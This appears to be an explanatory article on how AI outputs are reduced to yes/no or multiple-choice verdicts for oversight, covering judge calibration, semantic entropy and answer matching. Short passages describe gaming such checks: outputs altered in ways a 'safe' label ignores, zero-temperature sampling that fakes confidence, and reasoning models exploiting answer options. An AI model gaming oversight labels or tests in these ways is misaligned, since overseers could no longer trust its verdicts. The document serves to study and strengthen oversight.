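# Reducing free-form AI output to yes/no and multiple-choice decisions for oversight

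## What it means to reduce free text to a short list of answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, produce free text, but the people who oversee them usually need one of a few fixed answers. A moderator has to block a reply or let it through, an examiner has to mark an answer right or wrong, and a company has to decide whether an agent may run a command. So a rule, a second model or a person reduces the long text to one answer from a short fixed list, such as allow or block, yes or no, or A to D. This reduction lets overseers count results, but it discards most of what the model wrote.

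### One reply, three ways to a verdict

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". It permits four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A model might respond to the proposition about taxes by saying that as an AI it has no personal opinions, that high top rates can discourage investment, and that some wealthy people nonetheless pay a smaller share of their income in tax than their employees do. It is unclear which of the four answers matches that response.

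Such replies were common when Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the test to ten models without requiring them to choose an option. Four models never picked a listed option, and even the most compliant one failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. The team read 100 of the replies that didn't pick a listed option and found that the model had argued both sides in 63 of them.

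An overseer can get a verdict by making the model itself pick an answer. The overseer can add an instruction such as "you have to pick one of the four options", or restrict the model's vocabulary so that it can only produce a listed answer. A program can also read the probability that the model assigns to each option letter as its first token, without having it write an answer (tokens are the words or word fragments that models read and write). All of these methods elicit a new, much shorter reply instead of reading the original, and the two can disagree. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely first token with the answer in the written text for six models. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66% of cases, though in only 13% for the largest model of the same family. Those models and rates are long out of date, but overseers should still check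 whether a model's pick matches what it writes.

A second model can instead classify the free text. Wang and colleagues needed such a classifier for their comparison. Simple string matching agreed with human labels on 55% of replies. A small off-the-shelf language model agreed on 35% when given no examples, and on 99% after training on 1,000 labelled replies. General-purpose judges, which read an output and return a verdict, also have a consistency problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models scored the same responses ten times each. The scores varied with the random seed and bunched near the top of the scale, so ties were common.

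A human can also read the reply and classify it. Other methods are usually checked against human readings, but human readers make errors too. When two of the researchers on the Political Compass study sorted the 100 off-list replies into four categories (argues both sides, argues one side, refuses, none of these), they disagreed on 18. Ten of those disagreements were about whether the reply was a refusal.

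The choice among these methods changes the results a good deal. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) sums up the research on this by saying that answer extraction "is not neutral". In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried eight ways of getting listed answers from the same ten models, which had to predict how particular people would answer political surveys. One test checked whether a model gave the same answer when the options appeared as full text or as letters, and in the original or reversed order. For the larger models, chance-corrected agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give) was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model was restricted to the listed options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text. The low agreement therefore comes from using first-token probabilities rather than from limiting the model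 to listed options.

### The definition

A reduction is a function f from a set X of possible outputs to a decision set D, the short fixed list of allowed answers. For a safety check, X contains every text the model could write, and D might be {safe, unsafe}. Each member of D has an option name, which is its short label, and ideally an option definition, which is an explanation of what choosing it means. For example, "unsafe" might be defined as "would give real help to someone planning an attack". Two checks that use the same option names but define them differently are different reductions.

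The function can also return probabilities. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a "reader" that takes a question and a long text and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Their example is a doctor who reads a machine-written clinical note and assigns 20% to one condition and 80% to another. A threshold then converts the probabilities into a verdict, for example by flagging the output if "unsafe" gets 0.7 or more.

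### What becomes measurable

Verdicts are easier to compare than long replies, which can differ in many ways, because two verdicts either match or don't. An overseer can therefore count errors and keep a log that compares this month's outputs with last month's, as long as nobody has changed the options or their definitions in between. Verdicts are also easier for software to use. Tang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Typed Decision Models* that a program often needs one of a few known values plus a score that it can compare with a threshold. Allow-or-block checks on a coding agent's actions are one example, and Jev and other models that return only probabilities over listed options provide output in this format.

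The basic measures are simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases the judge misses, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% it would score by passing every case, because only 5% of cases are harmful. This share, called the base rate, also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Although the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

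If the judge returns a probability, the overseer can move the threshold for flagging an output to trade missed harmful outputs against false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, whatever the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful output scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, this judge misses one harmful output and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches both harmful outputs and still raises one false alarm.

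Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged, so a good AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability. Scores can be read as probabilities only if the judge is calibrated, which means that among answers assigned probability p, a fraction close to p are correct. If a calibrated judge assigns 100 outputs a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, about 80 of them should be unsafe. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between assigned probability and observed frequency, taken over groups of answers with similar assigned probabilities. For example, if a judge assigns 0.9 to 100 answers and 80 are correct, the gap is 0.10. If it assigns 0.6 to another 300 and 162 (54%) are correct, the gap is 0.06. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives an ECE of (100 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.06) / 400 = 0.07.

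Pooling test sets can make ECE misleadingly low. For example, a judge might give every output a 0.3 probability of being unsafe on two test sets of equal size, one with 10% unsafe outputs and one with 50%. Across both sets, 30% of outputs are unsafe, so ECE is zero. On each set alone, ECE is 0.2, and the judge cannot rank outputs because it gives them all the same score. Tang and Zheng report a milder real case from a study of detecting alignment failures. ECE was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median for single benchmarks was 0.168 because the average predicted probability didn't match each benchmark's base rate.

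With more than two options, calibration can be stronger or weaker. Confidence calibration covers only the top option. When that option gets a probability of 0.7, it is right 70% of the time. Classwise calibration applies the same test to every option separately, and distribution calibration applies it to the whole list of probabilities at once. The difference matters when people use the probabilities to make decisions. Band and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that someone with a calibrated forecast can work out the expected loss of a decision rule as accurately as someone with the true probabilities. Weaker kinds of calibration support weaker versions of that guarantee.

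### What the label leaves out

All of these measures compare verdicts with correct verdicts. They are blind to anything that the decision set has no option for.

Information theory puts a bound on what a verdict can contain. Let S be whatever the right action depends on, X the text and D the verdict. If the judge works from the text alone, then S can affect D only through X, and the data-processing inequality holds:

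I(S; D) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The classifier's verdict contains no more information about S than the text does, however good the classifier is. The two amounts are equal only if the verdict is a sufficient statistic for S, which means that someone who has the verdict learns nothing more about S from the text.

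Losing information does not always mean losing something useful. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) defined one signal as at least as informative as another if, for every set of possible actions, a user of the first can achieve any expected loss that a user of the second can. He proved that a signal is at least as informative as any coarsened or randomly scrambled version of it, which economists now call a garbling. He could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) covers the general equivalence. In the modern statement in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026), the preference for the original signal holds for any prior beliefs and any loss function.

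For oversight, we need only the direction of Blackwell's theorem that he proved first, and its proof is short. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sketches it. Someone with the full signal can coarsen it themselves and then follow whatever rule works best for the coarse version. An overseer with the text can therefore always achieve at least as high an expected payoff as one with only the label.

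Whether it lowers that payoff depends on the actions available. Suppose a judge has labelled some of a coding agent's patches "unsafe". Half are fixable patches with a careless security hole, and half are malicious patches with a deliberate back door that a repair would leave in place. Repairing a fixable patch is worth +10, repairing a malicious one is worth −20, and rejecting either is worth 0.

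An overseer who reads the patches and can tell them apart repairs the fixable ones and rejects the rest:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

An overseer who sees only the label has to treat all the patches alike. Repairing everything averages ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so the best policy is to reject everything, for 0. The reduction loses 5 per patch even though every label was correct. The loss would be the same even if the judge had no false positives or false negatives and its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

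The loss comes from putting outputs that call for different actions under one label. If repairing a fixable patch were worth −1, both overseers would reject every unsafe patch, and reading them would gain nothing. The loss within a label is the average payoff from taking the best action for each output, minus the average payoff from taking the best single action for all of them. It is zero exactly when the same action is best for every output with that label. If 80% of the unsafe patches were fixable, the overseer with only the label would repair them all and get 4, while the reader would get 8. Splitting "unsafe" into "unsafe, fixable" and "unsafe, malicious" would add one option and remove the loss, provided the judge can tell the two apart.

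An "unclear" option can be worth having for the same reason. QuantEcon's lecture includes a signal with three values, which one can read as "looks safe", "unclear" and "looks unsafe". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for safe outputs, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for unsafe outputs. If a coin toss assigns each "unclear" case to one of the other two values, the resulting two-valued signal is right 75% of the time. Suppose safe and unsafe outputs are equally common, and a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An overseer who can only allow or block averages 0.75 with either signal. Now suppose the overseer can also hand a case to a person, which is worth 0.7 after accounting for that person's time. With three values, the overseer does best to hand over the unclear 30%, which raises the average to 0.81. With two values, the overseer hands nothing over and stays at 0.75, because each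 verdict is right 75% of the time and handing a case over is worth only 0.7.

Which set of options is best depends on what the overseer can do. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a proof that if one signal is not a garbling of another, the first does strictly better than the second in some decision problem. So if two sets of options each preserve something that the other drops, each is better for some overseer.

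Reduction can help when the theorem's assumptions fail. The theorem compares ideal users, who can read any amount of text without time or effort. A person with one afternoon to review 10,000 transcripts may well do better with labels than with the text. The bound also assumes that the judge saw only the text. A judge that also has the agent's system logs can return a verdict containing information that the text lacks.

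Human verdicts lose information in the same way, even when the humans make no mistakes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model raters who may find several options reasonable but have to tick one. If 100 raters split evenly on whether a comment is toxic, it could be that half firmly think it is and half firmly think it isn't, or that all 100 find both answers defensible and picked one more or less at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that what the raters thought can be recovered from error-free tallies only if the list has an option for every combination of answers that a rater might endorse. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if raters use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Relying on a single rater is a separate problem. In their simulations, one rating per item led to a different allow-or-suppress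 decision from the full population of raters on 30% of items.

### Questions to put to any reduction

The first question about a reduction is who writes the options. The Political Compass Test has no neutral answer, so a reply that argues both sides matches none of its options. Röttger and colleagues doubt that a longer list would have fixed this, because the off-list replies varied so much. The second question is what the reduction discards, and whether any of it would have changed what the overseer did. The repair-or-reject example shows that accuracy figures cannot settle this, because they are calculated for a fixed set of options.

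Many different texts share each label, so an output can change in every way the label ignores and still get the same verdict. A developer who gains from reporting a high pass rate can make such changes, and so can a training process that rewards the label "safe".

The last question is where doubtful cases go. Sometimes the data format determines this. In Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings, Guerdan and colleagues could recover only a category that merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so doubtful ratings are grouped with harmless ones. The alternative is escalation, passing an uncertain case to a stronger model or a person, but this is far from universal. Tang and Zheng looked at 11 studies in which a typed decision model, which returns only probabilities over listed options, replaced one step of a larger system. Ten did not report where low-confidence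 answers went.

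## Grouping free answers by meaning to measure confidence

An overseer who wants to pass doubtful answers to a person needs a measure of doubt, and free text rarely comes with a reliable one. One option is to ask the model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as a confidence score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when that share matches the chance of being right. In their tests, the two matched when base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text, answered directly. They often didn't match for models with further training or models that reasoned step by step on maths problems.

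### From 20 answers to one number

Suppose a model answers "Which planet has the most known moons?" 20 times with random sampling. No two answers have the same wording, but each names one of three planets.

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 12 | 0.6 |
| Jupiter | 6 | 0.3 |
| Uranus | 2 | 0.1 |

Nakkiran and colleagues call this sorting rule a collapsing function, B. It takes a question and an answer and returns a class, so it is a reduction whose decision set is the list of possible meanings. Applying B to many samples turns a model that writes sentences into a classifier. The classifier predicts the largest class, here Saturn, and its semantic confidence is that class's share, 12/20 = 0.6. This confidence applies to the majority answer, whereas a user who got one of the Uranus replies has an answer that the model gives only a tenth of the time.

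The 0.6 is also an estimate. The exact probability of class k for question x is

π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every text z for which B(x, z) = k

where p(z | x) is the probability that the model replies to x with exactly the text z. There are far too many possible texts to add up, which is why researchers sample instead. With 20 samples, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.11. With 50, the number that Nakkiran and colleagues used, it is about 0.07.

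### B-calibration

Computing the score takes no correct answers, but checking it does. Let y be the correct answer to question x, and let k* be the class with the highest probability. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level c,

Pr( B(x, y) = k* | π_x(k*) = c ) = c

Among questions where the largest group has 60% of the answers, that group should be right 60% of the time. This is ordinary confidence calibration applied to the classifier that B creates.

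Plain B-calibration is stronger, because it covers the whole list of probabilities:

E[ e(B(x, y)) − π_x | π_x ] = 0

Here e(B(x, y)) is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Among questions where the model gives the same classes the same probabilities, each class has to be correct at a rate equal to its probability. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect language models to meet this condition in general. When there are many classes, even estimating how far a model falls short is computationally intractable. Their results therefore concern the weaker version.

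Both definitions apply to any B, even one that groups answers by their first letter. A model can be calibrated for one B and badly calibrated for another.

### Why next-token training could produce it

Nothing in next-token training mentions meaning, so it is surprising that calibration over meanings would come out of it. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by asking what a miscalibrated model would be missing. Suppose that whenever a model's largest class has probability 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. There is then an easy way to improve the model's predictions. On those questions, multiply the probability of every text in the largest class by 0.64, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The largest class falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the average prediction loss falls by

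0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 per question

Training pushes this loss down, so a well-trained model shouldn't leave such an easy gain on the table.

This argument is only partly proven. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, but earlier theory supports only a weaker form of this assumption.

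The adjustment is easy to learn when the model can estimate in advance which answer it will give. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Saturn" answers less likely, it needs to estimate before the first token how likely it is to end up at Saturn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates at every point in the answer, a small additional circuit is enough to make the adjustment, even if the model can't tell which answer is correct.

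The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't extend to models after reinforcement learning or preference training, which optimise something other than prediction loss. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, should also harm calibration on hard problems, because the model can't predict at the start which answer its reasoning will reach.

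### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used trivia (TriviaQA), hard factual questions (SimpleQA), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and mostly competition-level maths (OpenMathInstruct-2), with up to 10,000 questions from each. The prompts asked for a few words, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. A program extracted the final answer from most of the maths replies. A language model shortened the other replies to their core answers and, on the factual questions, also decided which answers matched. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

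Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Many of the instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, were miscalibrated and usually overconfident. For Qwen3-14B on the competition maths, the base model's calibration error was 0.03 or less for direct answers and 0.20 with chain of thought. The instruction-tuned version's error was at least 0.50 for direct answers and 0.15 with chain of thought. One of its direct-answer errors was 0.95, which is possible only if the model was almost fully confident and almost always wrong. That seems too large to be overconfidence alone, and the model may not have been answering in the format the program expected.

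A cleaner comparison uses three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

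With chain of thought, the base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the largest group was almost always right, but it often contained well under 100% of the answers. For an overseer, this is a less serious problem than overconfidence because it leads them to review too many answers instead of too few.

The team also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style on GSM8K, calibration was good where the add-on predicted well and poor for chain of thought, where it predicted badly. Fifteen points on one dataset are modest evidence, but the theory could easily have failed this test.

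The strongest result here is about models that few overseers will deal with, because most people use models that have had further training and that reason before they answer. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for the models people do use. They compared four measures of confidence on 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten answers per prompt. Only agreement among the final answers was well calibrated. When asked to state their confidence, models mostly gave one of a few high numbers, and for instruction-tuned models these numbers were unrelated to accuracy.

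Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so B had two classes instead of an open-ended list. They used calibration plots and ECE, but one of their main measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if confidence always exceeded accuracy by 0.2. But both studies included GSM8K with free numerical answers, so it remains unclear how much chain of thought harms calibration in current models.

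### Semantic entropy

The idea of grouping sampled answers by meaning is older than this theory. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are across meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the meanings c

When the 20 answers about moons are grouped by meaning, the entropy is 0.90. If each of the 20 wordings counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 20, or about 3.0, and the model would look far less certain than it is.

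Semantic entropy and semantic confidence can diverge because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split. If the other eight answers had all been Jupiter, entropy would be 0.67. If they had been eight different objects, it would be 1.50. Semantic confidence would be 0.6 in both cases. But an entropy of 0.90 is not a probability, so entropy can rank answers by how doubtful they are but can't be calibrated the way confidence can.

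Kuhn and colleagues grouped two answers together if each entailed the other in the context of the question. A small language model judged entailment, and its judgements matched hand labels 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the measure predicts wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten sampled answers per question, its average AUROC was 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A version that only counts the answers in each group did about as well as the version that uses token probabilities, so an overseer can apply the method to a model that returns only text.

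Later variants mostly change the grouping. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kernel Language Entropy, which replaces the separate groups with a weighted graph, so two answers can be partly alike. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), this variant and another based on nearest neighbours had the best reported results of their time at spotting incorrect answers. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) replaced the entailment test with clustering of numerical representations of the answers. This lost little accuracy and made the groups easier to inspect.

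### How the grouping changes the score

Suppose a nurse asks a model whether a patient can take a certain painkiller. Of 20 answers, nine say yes at 500 mg, eight say yes at 1,000 mg, and three say no. If confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, sorting them into yes and no gives 0.85, while also separating the doses gives 0.45.

Both scores could be perfectly calibrated, because they measure different things. The 0.85 would be a fair estimate of the chance that "yes" is right, but a nurse about to give the drug also needs the right dose. As with the fixable and malicious patches, answers that call for different actions belong in separate groups.

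Caveats disappear in the same way. When Nakkiran and colleagues used a language model to shorten answers to factual questions, they instructed it to keep only the core answer, so "Saturn, though I'm not certain" and a flat assertion that it is Saturn both become "Saturn". For places, they asked for only the most precise part, so "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle", and Portland in Oregon and Portland in Maine would both become "Portland". Losing these details does little harm on quiz questions with short reference answers, but it could matter a lot for medical or legal advice.

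The grouping can also be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998, and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error.

### Errors that repeat

Sampling can reveal an error only if the model doesn't make it every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. They warned that the method doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood from its training data.

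In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all matched it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because answers that never vary have the lowest possible entropy. The finding on model size is more informative. In two model families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so a growing share of the remaining errors was undetectable by this kind of check.

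If a model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 50 of them are wrong, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help find the 50 wrong answers. Calibration may also fail on topics where many people believe the same falsehood. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained an error detector on the internal activations of both the original model and a second model that read the original model's answer. This raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 on self-consistent errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on science questions.

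Agreement is also easy to fake. If a developer sets the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, the model will give practically the same answer every time, and its semantic confidence will be close to 1 however often it is wrong. An overseer who relies on these scores needs to control how the samples are drawn.

### Long answers

A biography or a clinical note makes many claims, and two versions may agree on some and differ on others, so grouping whole texts by meaning doesn't work well. One solution is to check each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking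 GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Band and colleagues instead judge a text by what its readers come to believe. They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers of its texts make calibrated forecasts about specific questions. In one of their examples, the model wrote a paragraph about a classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples, giving a 75% chance that the book was *Treasure Island* and a 15% chance that it was *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. A reader who relied on this paragraph would answer *Treasure Island* with 75% confidence.

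This approach leaves the text intact and simplifies only the reader's answer to a particular question. Its drawback is that the result depends on the reader and the questions. Two readers may take "I'm fairly sure" to mean different probabilities, and the model receives no penalty for a false claim that no question covers.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write this way and tested it with human readers, who were told to ignore their prior knowledge. On trivia questions, the readers' forecasts had an ECE of 0.116, compared with 0.404 for texts from a version trained only to be correct. Accuracy was about 60% in both cases. The method transferred only partly to biomedical questions, where ECE with a simulated reader was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the other version.

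Sampling did nearly as well on trivia without the special training. The team had a second model merge eight drafts into one paragraph and give a confidence level for each claim, based on how many drafts contained it. With a simulated reader, these paragraphs had an ECE of 0.112, compared with 0.108 for the trained model.

A model can also score better on long texts by making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right but less informative. When the trained model wrote biographies, 47% of its claims were correct, compared with 40% for the version trained only for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to a larger share of vague claims.

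More recent work attaches confidence to individual claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model breaks its answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence between 0 and 1, and learns to match these scores to the claims' correctness. It can then leave out the claims with the lowest confidence. But confidence scores still tend to be weak for individual claims. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that they were good at separating correct from incorrect lines in a long answer but much worse with single facts, where AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. A reviewer may therefore be able to use a low score to find the right line, but not to tell which fact in it is wrong.

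## Multiple-choice tests compared with free answers

Grouping answers by meaning lets a model write freely and sorts the answers afterwards. A multiple-choice test instead puts the possible answers in the prompt, so a program can grade a reply by comparing two letters. This makes grading fast and objective, but providing the options also changes the task. On knowledge tests, models often score higher when the prompt includes the options. On surveys of values, a fixed list can produce opinions that the same model wouldn't express in its own words.

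### Picking an answer and producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference formally. Let Q be a question and A_Q the set of all correct answers to it, in any wording. In a free-answer test, the model sees only Q and writes a response R. The grader then has to decide whether

R ∈ A_Q

which can be hard, because a correct answer can take many forms. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees Q together with one correct answer a and some wrong answers w₁, …, wₙ, and the grader only checks whether R = a. But the model now only has to tell a apart from the wrong answers, and any difference will do, even one that has nothing to do with the question.

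Picking an answer is also easier in a stricter sense. Anyone who could reliably verify a single answer could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But a method for passing these tests may not work for verifying a single answer, because it can rely on the guarantee that one option is right. Producing an answer is at least as hard as verifying one when only one answer is correct, but it can be easier when many are.

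One question in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The correct option is "0", and it is the only one without the unit J/K, so a model could find it by picking the odd one out. Gemma 3 27B instead calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K. The recorded choice therefore doesn't match the answer the model calculated.

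### Answering without the question

To measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to predict the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on items excluded from training.

| Test | Subject | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | Everyday situations | 25% | 93% |
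| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |

Attempts to improve these tests have sometimes made the problem worse. GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, has options that reveal more about the correct answer. MMLU-Pro added wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU questions, and the classifier's lead over chance grew from 14 to 31 percentage points. Machine-written wrong answers seem to have features that a classifier can learn to recognise.

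These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. A model that can also see the question may not need cues from the options.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the benefit more directly by giving 27 models the same questions with and without options. Suppose a model gets a share A_free of them right without options. If it guessed at random on the rest, then with k options it would score A_free + (1 − A_free)/k. Their measure of exploitation is whatever it scores beyond that:

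E = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k]

For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right in free text should get 70% right with four options by guessing on the rest. If it gets 80%, E is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

Large models that could see the options while reasoning scored much higher than their free answers would predict. When models had to reason before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance. Replacing one option in each question with "none of the above", which was sometimes the right answer, also reduced this advantage. Making the wrong answers harder did not reliably reduce it, and increased it for some models.

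### Inference or shortcut

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may be using the knowledge that the item is meant to test rather than cheating. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it could use the tested knowledge to notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question correctly.

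One test separates shortcuts from cases where a model works out the question from the options. Three models pick an option without seeing the question and then guess what the question was. A judge model compares each guess with the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models pick the right option and the guessed question doesn't match. On TruthfulQA, models could solve 83% of items from the options alone, but only 6% of items had a shortcut by this definition. The proportion with a shortcut was 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag. The judge agreed with human labels on 82% of the items checked.

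Earlier work on models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined cases where a model tried to work out the missing MMLU question. The model's guess matched the real question in 77% of the cases where it then picked the right option, and in 13% of those where it picked a wrong one.

A model may reproduce the question because it memorised the item in training, and the test would wrongly count this as legitimate inference. The *BenchMarker* audit found 47% of TruthfulQA items online.

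Working out a question from four possible answers takes skill, but a score earned that way doesn't measure how well a model answers without choices. Someone who asks a chatbot about recycling doesn't usually supply the right answer alongside three wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues give a good reason not to dismiss these benchmarks as trivial, but Chandak and colleagues are still right that the benchmarks test a different task.

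### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead of multiple choice. The tested model gets the question without options and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, then gets the question, this answer and a reference answer, and returns 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The tested model's answer can be more specific than the reference ("Labrador" for "dog") but has to cover everything in it, and numbers must agree to within 1%. This also reduces the answer to one of two options, but only after the tested model has written it, so the options can't help the model.

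The matcher doesn't have to know how to solve the problem. It only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit, and this turns out to make a big difference. Chandak and colleagues graded one model's answers to hard maths problems in several ways and compared the results with a program that checks mathematical answers by rule. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

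π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The most probable option text, with no options shown | 0.07 |

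A very small model that had the reference answer graded free answers far better than a model hundreds of times its size that didn't. When multiple-choice results disagreed with the rule-based check, 85% of the errors were false positives, in which the model being tested picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself.

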